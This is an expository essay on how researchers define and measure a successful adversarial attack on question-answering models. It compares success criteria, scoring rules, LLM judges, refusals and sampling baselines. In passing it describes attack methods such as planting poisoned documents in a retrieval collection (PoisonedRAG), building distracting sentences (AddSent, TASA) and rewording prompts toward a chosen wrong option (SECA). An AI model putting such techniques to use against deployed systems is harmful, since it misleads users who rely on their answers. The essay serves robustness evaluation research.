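# What Counts as a Successful Adversarial Attack on a Question-Answering Model

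## Attacks on question-answering models and the missing definition of success

A question-answering (QA) model answers questions using either a supplied passage or what it learned in training. An adversarial attack is an edit to the question or its accompanying text that is meant to make the model fail. Researchers run these attacks to find out how much of a model's good test score depends on the exact form of the test. The number of successful attacks they report depends on what they count as a success. Some accept any change in the model's answer. Others require the edit to preserve the correct answer or the meaning, and some also require the edited text to read naturally.

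In an invented example, the passage is "Mara Lindqvist founded the Halden observatory in 1911. Its telescope was installed in 1914." The question is "In what year was the observatory founded?" The gold answer is the one a dataset records as correct for the original question, in this case 1911. The perturbation is the edit an attacker makes.

### Kinds of question answering, and what an attacker can edit

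*QA Dataset Explosion* (2021), a survey of QA datasets, sorts them by the form of the answer. In extractive QA, the model copies a stretch of the passage ("1911"). In multiple-choice QA, it picks from options given with the question ("1911" or "1914"). In categorical QA, the answer comes from a fixed set, most often yes and no. In free-form QA, the model composes the answer, so "1911", "in 1911" and "Lindqvist founded it in 1911" are all correct. *In ChatGPT We Trust?* (2023) uses nearly the same four types and notes that each has its own metrics. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but grading free-form answers requires deciding whether two differently worded answers agree. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes using a language model to compare the output with a reference answer.

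Question-answering (QA) models also differ in the evidence they receive. A model may get one passage, a set of documents, or nothing, in which case it relies on what it learned in training. In retrieval-based QA, usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents from a large collection and a language model then answers from them.

When a model answers questions about a single passage, an attacker can edit the passage or the question. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) add a sentence to the passage and leave the question unchanged. They describe an attack more generally as turning a passage, question and answer (p, q, a) into a new triple (p′, q′, a′), so even the correct answer may change. If the model gets no passage, the attacker can edit only the question.

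Multiple-choice items also have options, which an attacker can target or edit. *SECA* (2025) rewords the prompt, under constraints on meaning and coherence, to try to make a chosen wrong option more probable. *LANTERN* (2026) edits the options instead, such as by replacing a wrong one with "None of These", and keeps exactly one option correct. An attacker can also shuffle the options. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared several kinds of edit on four models and six datasets, some of which ask for beliefs instead of facts. Answers were much less consistent when the options changed order (mean consistency 0.407) than under paraphrase (0.913). *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) reviews similar earlier findings, including the suggestion that multiple-choice tests may partly measure sensitivity to formatting. Shuffling preserves the meaning but can move the correct option to another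 letter, so anyone who compares letters instead of option texts will count some answers as changed when the model chose the same option.

When a model retrieves documents, an attacker can also target the document collection. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), the attacker plants five documents per target question in a collection of millions and succeeds if the model gives a wrong answer chosen beforehand. *PoisonedRAG* checks whether that answer appears as a string in the output, and a manual check gave similar success rates. *ToxicRAG* (2026) allows one planted document per question and judges success by meaning instead of string matching. *Architecture Matters* (2026) compares two ways of writing the planted text, with the same wrong target answer for both so that only the writing differs.

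In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) instead let the attacker edit only the question. They assume that the reworded question retrieves the same documents as the original, but in a deployed system it might not. If the model then failed because it received the wrong documents, the fault would lie with the search component.

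### Why images offer no template

Adversarial examples first drew attention in image classification. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a network misclassify pictures with changes a person could hardly see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why this counts as an error. An image stored with 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier has no good reason to react to a smaller change. Yet a change the size of the smallest bit altered the output of the image classifier GoogLeNet.

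The definition that comes out of this is short. With F for the classifier, x for the original picture and x̃ for the altered one, an attack succeeds if

$$F(\tilde{x}) \neq F(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert \leq \epsilon$$

where the double bars measure the size of the difference, for example the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is a small limit. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes norms of this kind as a good proxy for what people notice in images, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still sets the problem up in the same way.

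If that limit keeps a change invisible, the picture's correct label stays the same and no viewer suspects an edit. But even with images, the limit does not always mean invisibility. Goodfellow and his co-authors also used a much larger change, ε = 0.25, on pictures of handwritten digits, and defended it by arguing that people can still read the digits. This is a different test, because it requires only that the correct label stay the same.

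Text has no such limit. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that readers can always tell two different sentences apart. Synonyms, paraphrases and added sentences all visibly change the text. The one near-exception is a group of attacks by Boucher and colleagues, described in *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), that insert invisible characters or swap letters for look-alikes from other alphabets. The sentence then looks the same on a screen, but the model receives different symbols.

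A small edit can also cause a large change in meaning. Deleting one letter from the example question turns it into "In what year was the observatory funded?", which the passage does not answer. "When did Mara Lindqvist set up the observatory?" shares far fewer words with the original, but its answer is still 1911. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, therefore says that attacks on reading comprehension should not change the "should-be" output, meaning the correct answer. If the correct answer changes along with the model's answer, the attack has not shown that the model made an error.

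### A goal and a set of constraints

Morris and colleagues propose a general form to replace the image definition. The attacker starts from an input x that the model F handles correctly and looks for an altered input x_adv such that

$$G(F, x_{adv}) \;\wedge\; C_1(x, x_{adv}) \;\wedge\; \dots \;\wedge\; C_n(x, x_{adv})$$

is true. G is the goal. In an untargeted attack any wrong output meets it; in a targeted attack only one particular wrong output does. An attacker who wants the answer 1923 and gets 1914 has fooled the model and still missed the target. Each C is a constraint on the edit, and it either holds or fails.

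The constraints fall into four families, which the paper illustrates with a line from Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" A semantic constraint rules out "a winter's day", and a grammatical constraint rules out "Shall I compares thee". An overlap constraint limits how many characters may differ. A non-suspicion constraint requires that readers can't tell the text has been altered, which rules out "Am I gonna compare thee" even though it keeps the meaning. The attacker's situation determines which constraints apply. A plagiarist trying to get past a checker needs grammatical prose. Someone who uploads an altered copy of a pirated PDF has little need to hide the changes, because readers know about them and don't mind.

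Morris and his co-authors developed this form for language models in general and tested it on text classifiers, not on QA models. It also applies to QA, since nothing in it depends on the kind of output. However, none of the four families directly requires that the correct answer stay the same. The paper treats preserving meaning as the usual way to ensure this, but admits exceptions. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The reverse is common in QA, where adding a sentence changes what a passage means but may not change the correct answer to the question.

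The paper opens with the complaint that attacks on language models "lack a shared definition of what constitutes a successful attack". A higher reported success rate can therefore come from a better attack or simply from looser constraints. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) had already collected conflicting definitions in an appendix. One covers inputs that humans cannot detect, while another requires only that somebody designed the input to cause poor performance.

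The complaint is still current. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks on text and vision models, finds three methods in use for deciding success (matching keywords, running a classifier, asking a judge) and warns that a success rate that is high under one can be much lower under another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports that in red teaming, where testers try to draw harmful output from a model, the meaning of "attack success rate" varies even within single studies. Neither paper is specifically about QA.

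### Attack success rate and adversarial accuracy

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked examples that count as successes. The natural next question is which examples go into the denominator. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) uses a common answer:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{examples answered correctly before the attack and wrongly after it}}{\text{examples answered correctly before the attack}}$$

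The denominator excludes questions that the model originally could not answer. Sharma and colleagues keep this denominator but count a failure in the numerator only if the edited question still means the same as the original.

Adversarial accuracy is the model's accuracy on the examples after the attack, normally over the whole test set. Jia and Liang compute it as an average of F1, a score that gives partial credit for words shared with the gold answer. This average doesn't show whether the model got any particular question right or wrong, so it can't be used to calculate an attack success rate (ASR). *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* (2024) likewise reports the drop in average performance between the original and the attacked test set.

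One result from Sharma and colleagues shows how far apart the two measures can be. They tested GPT-5-mini on FaithEval, a set of questions whose passages deliberately contradict common knowledge, and scored whether its answers were faithful to the passage. The strongest attack reduced the share of faithful answers from 72% to 22%, a fall of 50 percentage points. The ASR for the same attack is 70.3%, because its denominator leaves out the 28% of questions that the model got wrong before the attack. As a share of all questions, the same successes would be about 51%.

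Their adversarial accuracy is also odd because the model gets credit only if its answer is faithful and the edited question passes the equivalence test. A rewording that changes the question's meaning therefore lowers the adversarial accuracy without raising the ASR, even when the model answers it well.

### Five edits to one question

Suppose that the model answers the original observatory question correctly, with "1911", and that an attacker then tries five edits.

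- (A) The question becomes "When was the observatory established?" and the model answers 1914.
- (B) It becomes "In what year did the observatory open?", which the passage does not settle, and the model answers 1914.
- (C) The attacker adds the sentence "The Moss observatory was founded in 1923" to the passage, and the model answers 1923.
- (D) The question becomes "In what year was the telescope installed?" and the model still answers 1911.
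- (E) The attacker paraphrases the question and the model answers "in 1911".

Which of these are successes? Here are the verdicts of five tests, all of which have some claim to the word.

| Test for success | A | B | C | D | E | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The output string differs from the earlier one | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 80% |
| The output disagrees with the gold answer 1911 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 60% |
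| It disagrees, and 1911 is still the correct answer | yes | no | yes | no | no | 40% |
| It disagrees, and the edited text means the same as the original | yes | no | no | no | no | 20% |
| The output is wrong for the edited example | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 80% |

Only A passes every test. The first and last rows give the same rate, but the first includes E where the last includes D. In E, the only error is in the string comparison. In D, the model has clearly made a mistake, but four of the five tests don't detect it because the mistake was to leave the answer unchanged.

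B is harder to classify. The model is wrong, because the passage doesn't give an opening year and a model that can decline to answer should have done so. But the attacker has asked a new question, so B is poor evidence that the model is sensitive to wording alone.

Whether C counts as a success depends on two further choices. The first is which text has to keep its meaning. The edited passage fails an equivalence test because it makes a claim that the original did not, but the question is unchanged, so a test applied to the question alone would accept C and raise the fourth row to 40%. The second is how to read "the observatory" now that the passage mentions two. Most readers would probably still take it to mean Halden, which the passage is about, and answer 1911. A reader who finds the question ambiguous would remove C from the third row as well. Requiring natural wording would not restore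 the agreement, because the edited questions all read like ordinary English and at most the Moss sentence might seem out of place.

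## Answer change

Evaluators have to decide whether the model failed before they ask whether an edit preserved the meaning or reads naturally. Attacks in QA papers are designed to cause at least five kinds of failure. Below, x is the original example (the question with any passage), x′ is the edited example, F is the model and a is the gold answer.

- The model's answer differs from its earlier answer: F(x′) ≠ F(x).
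- The model's answer differs from the gold answer: F(x′) ≠ a.
- The model was right and is now wrong: F(x) = a and F(x′) ≠ a.
- The model gives a particular wrong answer t that the attacker chose: F(x′) = t.
- The average F1 over the test set falls, with no verdict on single examples.

### What each goal counts

Suppose a test set has six questions, the gold answer to each is 1911, and the attacker wants the model to answer 1923. Every edit the attacker makes leaves 1911 correct.

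| Answer before and after | Differs from earlier answer | Differs from gold answer | Right, now wrong | Chosen answer 1923 | F1 before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1911, then 1914 | yes | yes | yes | no | 1, then 0 |
| 1911, then 1923 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1, then 0 |
| 1914, then 1911 | yes | no | no | no | 0, then 1 |
| 1914, then 1914 | no | yes | no | no | 0, then 0 |
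| 1914, then 1923 | yes | yes | no | yes | 0, then 0 |
| 1923, then 1923 | no | yes | no | yes | 0, then 0 |
| Result | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 | average falls from 0.33 to 0.17 |

If the gold answer is 1911 and the model first answers 1914, an edit that changes the answer to 1911 corrects the error, yet it counts as a success when success means any change from the earlier answer. When success instead means a mismatch with the gold answer, an edit that leaves the answer at 1914 counts even though it did nothing. Requiring a right answer before the attack excludes both cases, but it also excludes a change from 1914 to 1923, which would matter to someone who wants to spread a false date. A targeted attack meant to produce 1923 also counts as successful when the model's answer was already 1923, unless the attacker first drops such questions.

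Gains and losses offset each other in the average. Here the model lost two right answers and gained one. If the edits had corrected one more wrong answer, the average would not have changed.

Comparing with the earlier answer does have a practical advantage. It needs no gold answers, so it works on questions that nobody has labelled.

An attack's search and scoring can also have different goals. The search in *SECA* targets the wrong option to which the model already assigns the highest probability, but the scoring accepts any wrong option, provided that a language model evaluator judges the accompanying explanation false or unfaithful to the prompt.

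### Exact match and F1

Each of these goals needs a rule for deciding when two answers agree. The two standard rules compare words. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, define both for a candidate answer c and a set A of gold answers. In slightly rearranged form:

$$\text{EM}(c, A) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{F1}(c, A) = \max_{a \in A} \frac{2\,|t(a) \cap t(c)|}{|t(a)| + |t(c)|}$$

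Here t splits an answer into words. F1 combines precision (the share of the candidate's words that occur in the gold answer) and recall (the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the candidate), and it is 0 when the two answers have no words in common.

In case E of the observatory example, the model's correct answer "in 1911" is not identical to "1911", so exact match is 0. The first answer has two words, the second has one, and they share one word, so F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 0.67. Evaluators often delete punctuation and stop words (common words such as "in") before they compare answers, which would make both scores 1 here. The verdict on case E can therefore depend on a preprocessing step that few readers will look up.

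Bulian and colleagues also give an example of a wrong answer with the same F1 as "in 1911", which is correct. The question is what, apart from many sunny days, is typical of the weather in Southern California. The gold answer is "infrequent rain" and the model answers "rain", which has an F1 of 0.67, so no F1 threshold can accept "in 1911" and reject "rain". Projects in which people write questions to defeat a model sometimes use an F1 threshold anyway, because they need a verdict on each question.

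Word overlap can also give a wrong answer a high score and a correct answer a low one. "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84 against the gold answer "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a different claim. "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 against "50–140 cm", which is the same length. Bulian and colleagues add that F1 does not behave like a graded scale, since the ratio of equivalent to non-equivalent answers is similar across the non-zero scores. A fall in average F1 from 0.6 to 0.3 therefore does not mean that the answers became half as correct.

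### QA-Attack

In *Deceiving Question-Answering Models*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2024) present QA-Attack, which replaces a few words in the passage, five in the basic setting. The replacements come from BERT, a language model that can fill in a blank in a sentence. They state the goal as F(q, C′) ≠ a, where F is the model under attack, q is the question and C′ is the edited passage. The problem statement defines a by F(q, C) = a, where C is the original passage, so a is the model's own answer before the edit. But the algorithm printed a few pages later lists a as the "reference answer", which normally means the gold answer.

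The main experiments report F1 and exact match after the attack, averaged over each dataset, rather than scoring either version, so in practice the goal is to lower those averages. The attack lowers the F1 of the model T5 from 88.9 to 4.67 on SQuAD 1.1, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. The abstract claims a better success rate than earlier attacks, but the main tables don't include one.

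Some scores in these tables are also inconsistent. An exact match always has an F1 of 1, so average F1 can't be lower than the share of exact matches. Yet for T5, Li and colleagues report an F1 of 4.67 and an exact match of 5.68 on SQuAD 1.1, and an F1 of 3.61 and an exact match of 24.42 on NewsQA, a dataset built from news articles. The two columns can't both be the ordinary scores for the same answers. The drop is so large that most answers probably did change, but the exact figures are hard to trust. The version of *Deceiving question-answering models* published in *Neural Networks* in 2025 has the same goal, scoring and two pairs of numbers.

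One of the printed examples shows that the stated goal is too loose. The question is "Who ruled the Duchy of Normandy?" and the passage describes the duchy under Richard I. Before the attack, the model answers "The French crown". The edit replaces Richard I with William I, and the model then answers "William I of Normandy". This answer differs from both the model's first answer and the one the original passage supports, so the attack meets the goal on either reading of a. But the first answer was already wrong, and the new one is a sensible reading of the edited passage.

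### When two answers are equivalent

Bulian and colleagues use a definition of answer equivalence instead of word overlap. A candidate can replace the gold answer if it contains at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading and not too much unnecessary detail. Both conditions depend on the question and the passage. For example, "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" when the question asks what types of teachers are retiring.

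The relation holds in only one direction. A candidate may improve on the gold answer and still pass, so "infrequent rain" would pass against "rain", but "rain" fails against "infrequent rain". A string comparison of a model's answers before and after an edit treats an improvement from "rain" to "infrequent rain" the same as a loss in the other direction.

Bulian and colleagues collected over 23,000 human ratings of answers that several QA models gave on SQuAD, to measure how often word matching goes wrong. The raters judged that 55% of the answers that were not exact matches were equivalent to the gold answer. Two randomly chosen ratings of the same answer agreed 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84. The models were not under attack, and a strong attack would produce a larger share of real errors. Still, a researcher who counts every lost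 exact match as a success is likely to count many right answers as successful attacks.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, show how much the grading method can matter when only the wording of the prompt changes. They put the questions from six benchmarks into twelve prompt templates each and graded seven models both by the usual automatic rules and by an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether an answer matches the gold answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates under the automatic rule. The standard deviation was 0.28 under that rule and 0.005 under the judge.

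That comparison changes both what is scored and how it is scored, because the automatic rule for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the options and ignores the written answer. The mathematics benchmark provides clearer evidence, since its automatic rule recognises equivalent expressions and gives results about as stable as the judge's. A good comparison rule, with or without a language model, removes much of the apparent sensitivity.

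Changing the prompt template can still change whether a model answers correctly. Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. The grade was the same under every template for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 52% of those on GPQA-Diamond, a much harder science test, and 73% overall. They conclude that the template has minimal impact, which is fair for average accuracy. But an attacker needs only one bad wording per question, and 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others.

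### How far to trust a judge of answers

LLM judges usually agree with people more than word matching does. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) compares automated verdicts with human ones on 300 factual questions. Language models agree best with the human verdicts, followed by F1 with a threshold of 0.2 and then exact match, although the order varies with the dataset and the model under test.

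Published agreement figures depend a good deal on the questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98.0% agreement between judge and annotator on questions with a single answer, 99.3% on those with several and 100% on ambiguous ones. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, has 92.67% agreement. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which grades answers in three classes, has agreement between 90.13% and 93.36%, and its Cohen's kappa, another measure corrected for chance, is between 0.815 and 0.877.

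For attacks, the direction of a judge's errors matters more than their number. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) tests a judge on legal questions and finds 88.30% agreement with people. The judge rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.80% of all cases, and accepted one that they rejected in only 0.90%. People accepted 72% of the answers, so the judge rejected 15% of those. If this judge's errors occurred at random, an attack that changed the wording of every answer but never made the model wrong would have a success rate of about 15%.

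The risk grows when the judge also guides the search for attacks. In their black-box attacks (where the attacker sees only the model's output), Sharma and colleagues use the same judge and rubric to guide the search and to give the final verdict. Such a search favours whatever the judge marks as a failure, including correct answers it marks wrongly. Two people checked 150 examples and agreed well with the judge overall (kappas of 0.799 and 0.860), but they confirmed only 75% and 87% of the failures it marked.

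Partly correct answers are hard to grade with a yes-or-no judge. In one attack printed by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-5-nano names five subsidiaries of a bank before the edit and only three of them after it, all correct. *ListQA* (2026) has the judge grade each element of a list and then computes F1 over the elements, with 92.8% agreement with people and a kappa of 0.793. If the five names are the gold answer, the shorter list has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.75. This score describes the loss better than a verdict of "wrong", but the researcher still has to say how large a loss counts as a successful attack.

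A graded judge leaves the same decision open. The one described in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compares the two answers twice, in different orders. It gives each comparison 0, 2 or 4 points, divides by 4 and averages the two results. A final score of 0.5 can mean that both comparisons found partial agreement, or that one found full agreement and the other none.

### Refusals

A model may answer the original question correctly, then reply to the edited one that the passage does not contain the answer. This normally counts as a successful attack if the goal is any changed or wrong answer. The reply gets 0 on exact match and F1, as an invented date would. In a targeted attack, it counts as a success only if refusal was the target.

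Sharma and colleagues sometimes made abstention the goal of the attack. They adapted SECA so that, where the attacker can see the model's output probabilities, the search raises the probability of the words "Unable to answer". They then had a language model label the failures. It labeled 56.4% of the failures caused by this attack as abstentions, a category that covers refusals, hedging and claims of insufficient information. For the two black-box attacks, which did not target abstention, the figures were 23.4% and 22.7%.

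The target phrase probably explains only part of the difference. PAIR, one of the two black-box methods, also ran against the small open models without that phrase as its target, and 44.3% of its failures there were labeled as abstentions. So the smaller models may refuse more readily. The labels are also independent, so a single failure can have several or none.

One of the printed examples supports counting refusals as answer changes. In the passage, farmers in Wyoming get rid of the local hawks, and their chickens then suffer less disease. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite correctly answers a question about what would most likely happen next, but when the question is slightly reworded, it replies that it is unable to answer from the passage. That reply is false, since the passage does contain the answer. This is a failure for someone who relies on the system, because they lose an answer that the model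 could give to the original wording.

A refusal arguably should not count as a successful attack, because it gives the user no false date or invented fact. Sharma and colleagues present their results as hallucinations, meaning unfaithful or fabricated output, and many readers would not expect that term to cover "unable to answer". The judge's rubric in their study also allows a good answer to state that the context lacks enough information. A refusal may be the right response to a slightly altered question. In another printed example, the original question asks for the initial suspected cause of an earthquake, and the edited version asks for the leading theory. The passage names an initial suspected cause and then reports that experts disagreed, so MiniMax-M2.1 had some reason to decline. Always counting refusals as failures would also make a cautious model look less robust than one that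 guesses.

The original scoring in SECA avoids the problem, because a plain refusal does not choose a wrong option.

Both sides have a point, and they are mostly addressing different claims. A refusal is good evidence that rewording can keep the user from getting an answer, but poor evidence that it makes a model state falsehoods. It therefore makes sense to report refusals and false answers separately. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) already grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and an attack success rate could be split the same way. The split would be somewhat noisy, since the judge and a human annotator in that work agreed in only 84% of cases on whether the model had abstained. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, only the judge labeled the response an abstention.

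### Chance and the unedited baseline

A language model normally draws each next word at random according to its probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong answer the next time. Some of the wrong answers that follow an edit would therefore have happened without it.

SECA's experiments show that sampling alone can change a model's answer. SECA reports ASR@K, the share of questions for which at least one of K tries succeeds, with K usually 30. The target models ran at temperature 1.0, which samples from their probabilities unaltered. For comparison, SECA also tested the original, unedited questions with thirty tries each. These counted as successful attacks for 48.20% of the questions on Llama-3-3B, 63.52% on Llama-3-8B and 10.19% on Qwen-2.5-7B. All of them had passed a filter that kept only questions on which every target model gave the correct option the highest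 probability. Other answers could still have some probability, and thirty tries made them more likely to appear at least once.

If a question fails with probability p on each independent try, the probability of at least one failure in K tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^K$$

With p = 0.022 and K = 30, this is already 49%, so an attack can appear to succeed about half the time against a model that answers the question correctly 98 times in 100.

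Could one measure the unedited failure rate on a single try and calculate the rest? Not reliably, because questions differ in p. On the questions about US history, Llama-3-3B failed 5% of the time on a single try without any edit. If every question had p = 0.05, the formula would predict 79% after thirty tries. The measured figure is 59%, presumably because the failures cluster in certain questions while others almost never fail. The baseline therefore has to be measured with the same K as the attack, and the quantity of interest is the difference:

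$$\text{ASR@}K(\text{edited}) - \text{ASR@}K(\text{unedited})$$

Comparing an attack's success rate with the failure rate on the unedited questions can change which model looks weakest. SECA's attack succeeds 80.29% of the time on Llama-3-3B, 81.24% on Llama-3-8B and 36.86% on Qwen-2.5-7B, but the gains over the unedited questions are about 32, 18 and 27 percentage points. Llama-3-8B has the highest success rate but the smallest gain. The baseline can also show that an attack is worse than no attack, rather than just weak. GCG, an older method that tends to fill the prompt with gibberish, succeeds only 9.86% of the time on Llama-3-8B, and the model failed far more often on the unedited questions.

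If success means that the model is right before the edit and wrong after it, one try at the unedited question isn't enough. A single right answer shows only that the model can answer the question, and a second try might have failed even without the edit. Sharma and colleagues address this with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, so in principle the unedited question gets the same answer every time.

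Even with greedy decoding, an attacker who tests hundreds of rewordings and keeps the worst may succeed by luck, because each rewording is another chance to find one on which the model happens to fail. A fair comparison would test an equal number of ordinary paraphrases, chosen without any search, and keep the worst one for each question. Hua and colleagues' results suggest that this baseline could be high. They also used greedy decoding, and twelve unoptimised templates produced both right and wrong answers to nearly half of the GPQA-Diamond questions.

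## Preservation of the correct answer

Answer preservation is the condition that a careful human reader of the edited example would still give the gold answer. Let h(p, q) be the answer that such a reader gives to question q from passage p, and let p′ and q′ be the texts after the edit. The condition is then

$$h(p', q') = a$$

where a is the gold answer and the equals sign allows for equivalent wordings. Requiring the edit to preserve the meaning is the usual way to secure this, but either condition can hold without the other.

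| | The correct answer stays the same | The correct answer changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The meaning stays the same** | Case A: the question becomes "When was the observatory established?" The answer is still 1911. | The question is "Which verb does the passage use for what Lindqvist did in 1911?" The attacker changes "founded" in the passage to "established", and the answer changes with it. |
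| **The meaning changes** | Case C: the attacker adds "The Moss observatory was founded in 1923" to the passage. The answer is still 1911. | Case D: the question becomes "In what year was the telescope installed?" The answer is now 1914. |

An edit that keeps the meaning can change the correct answer when the question is about the wording of the text, such as its spelling or a speaker's exact words. Such questions are probably rare in QA datasets. Changing the meaning while keeping the answer is much easier, because a question is usually about one fact in the passage and an attacker can alter almost anything else.

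However, answer preservation is too weak a criterion on its own. An attacker could replace the whole passage with one about polar exploration and ask, "In what year did Roald Amundsen reach the South Pole?" The answer is still 1911, so the edit meets the criterion even though nothing of the original example remains. A wrong answer would be an error, but we would learn nothing from it about how the model handles variations on the observatory question.

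### Jia and Liang's two requirements

By 2017, the best system on SQuAD had reached an F1 of 84.7, against 91.2 for people. Jia and Liang suspected that such systems mostly matched words between question and passage. They argued that accuracy under attack is meaningful only if each new example, made up of a passage p′, a question q′ and an answer a′, meets two requirements. A human must judge a′ to be the correct answer to q′ given p′, and the example must be "close" to the original, though Jia and Liang gave no measure of closeness.

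Jia and Liang let the meaning of the passage change but preserved the correct answer. Paraphrasing would have preserved both, but programs in 2017 could not paraphrase reliably, and most edits to a sentence change its meaning. They added a sentence to the end of the passage, which they call compatible if it does not contradict the correct answer. A compatible sentence that resembles an answer to the question without being one is a distractor.

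Their main attack, AddSent, builds the distractor in four steps:

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the gold answer from a prepared list, in this case "Central Park".
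3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crdworkers each correct the grammar, and three more remove any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible.

AddSent then tries each remaining sentence (at most five) and keeps the one that leads to the model's worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks one at random without running the model.

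The first step protects the answer most, because it makes the distractor answer a different question. Case C lacks this protection because its question does not name the observatory. AddSent would probably find no word to replace in that question and would then return the example unedited. If the question named the Halden observatory, AddSent could replace the name, and the distractor would clearly be about something else.

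Another attack, AddAny, adds ten words in any order. It starts with random common words and repeatedly replaces them with other common words or words from the question, keeping whichever replacement most lowers the model's expected F1. The search does not check that the result is compatible with the correct answer. Jia and Liang considered a check unnecessary because the strings are gibberish and so cannot contradict anything. They later read 100 of the strings that had made a model fail and found no contradictions.

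The table gives average F1. The two model averages for AddOneSent come from the scores that Jia and Liang list for each model.

| | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddAny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sixteen published models | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 | not run |
| The four main models | 75.7 | 31.3 | 43.4 | 6.7 |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 | not run |

The human score falls by 13.1 points under AddSent, but this does not necessarily mean that the distractors mislead people. AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions of each example, so occasional mistakes add up, as they do when a model gets repeated tries at an unedited question. If five groups of workers each failed independently on 7.4% of the examples, at least one group would fail on about 32% without any attack, more than the actual shortfall of 20.5 points. AddOneSent is the fairer check because people see only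 one version of each example. Their score falls by 3.4 points, compared with an average fall of 28.8 points for the sixteen models.

When the four main models failed under AddSent, their wrong answers came from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. For people, the figure was only 27.3%, so most of their errors had little to do with the added sentence.

Jia and Liang also read 100 randomly chosen examples on which AddSent had made one model fail. In one of them, the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the distractor still answered the original question and contradicted the gold answer. They also found seven minor grammar errors, none of which made a sentence hard to understand. They were right to sample failures, because an attacker would count these as successes. With one bad example in 100, the true rate could be as high as about 5%, which is still small compared with the fall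 in the models' scores.

A model's score against one kind of distractor may not carry over to another. Jia and Liang retrained a model on examples from the first three steps of AddSent, and its F1 under the attack rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they used different fake answers and put the distractor at the start of the passage, the retrained model scored only 39.2.

### TASA

AddSent depends on crowdworkers, which makes it expensive. *TASA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) automates the construction of distractors and also edits the original text. It takes the sentence that contains the gold answer and makes two new sentences from it. The first replaces the original sentence and uses synonyms for the words it shared with the question, so it matches the question less closely. The second is added to the end of the passage. It keeps the shared words but changes names and other nouns, and it contains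 a fake answer.

In the observatory example, the reworded sentence could be "Mara Lindqvist established the Halden observatory in 1911" and the distractor "Ingrid Solberg founded the Bergen observatory in 1923". The word "founded" now occurs only in the sentence with the wrong date.

To protect the answer, Cao and colleagues run an answerability filter on the passages with a reworded sentence. The filter is a language model trained on SQuAD 2.0, a version of SQuAD that includes questions the passage cannot answer. It discards any edited passage that no longer seems to answer the question. (Further filters use similarity and perplexity.)

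The filter recognised only 81.8% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. Because it tests only whether the question has an answer, it can also accept a passage that now supports an answer other than the gold one.

Distractors can affect the gold answer, although Cao and colleagues say they cannot and therefore do not apply the filter to them. AddSent alters words of the question, whereas TASA deliberately keeps most of the words that the original sentence shares with the question. If that sentence were "Mara Lindqvist founded the observatory in 1911", TASA could add "Ingrid Solberg founded the observatory in 1923". The passage would then give two answers to the question "When was the observatory founded?"

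Cao and colleagues tested how often the gold answer remained correct after an attack. They applied TASA and two older attacks to each of 150 SQuAD examples, and 63 non-expert annotators judged whether the gold answer was true, false or impossible to determine from the edited passage. The F1 scores below are for a BERT-based QA model, which scored 88.2 on the original questions.

| Attack | Edit to the passage | Gold answer preserved | F1 after the attack |
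| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | replaces words with synonyms | 79.9% | 78.2 |
| T3 | adds a distracting sentence | 85.9% | 78.9 |
| TASA | rewords one sentence and adds a distractor | 79.1% | 50.9 |

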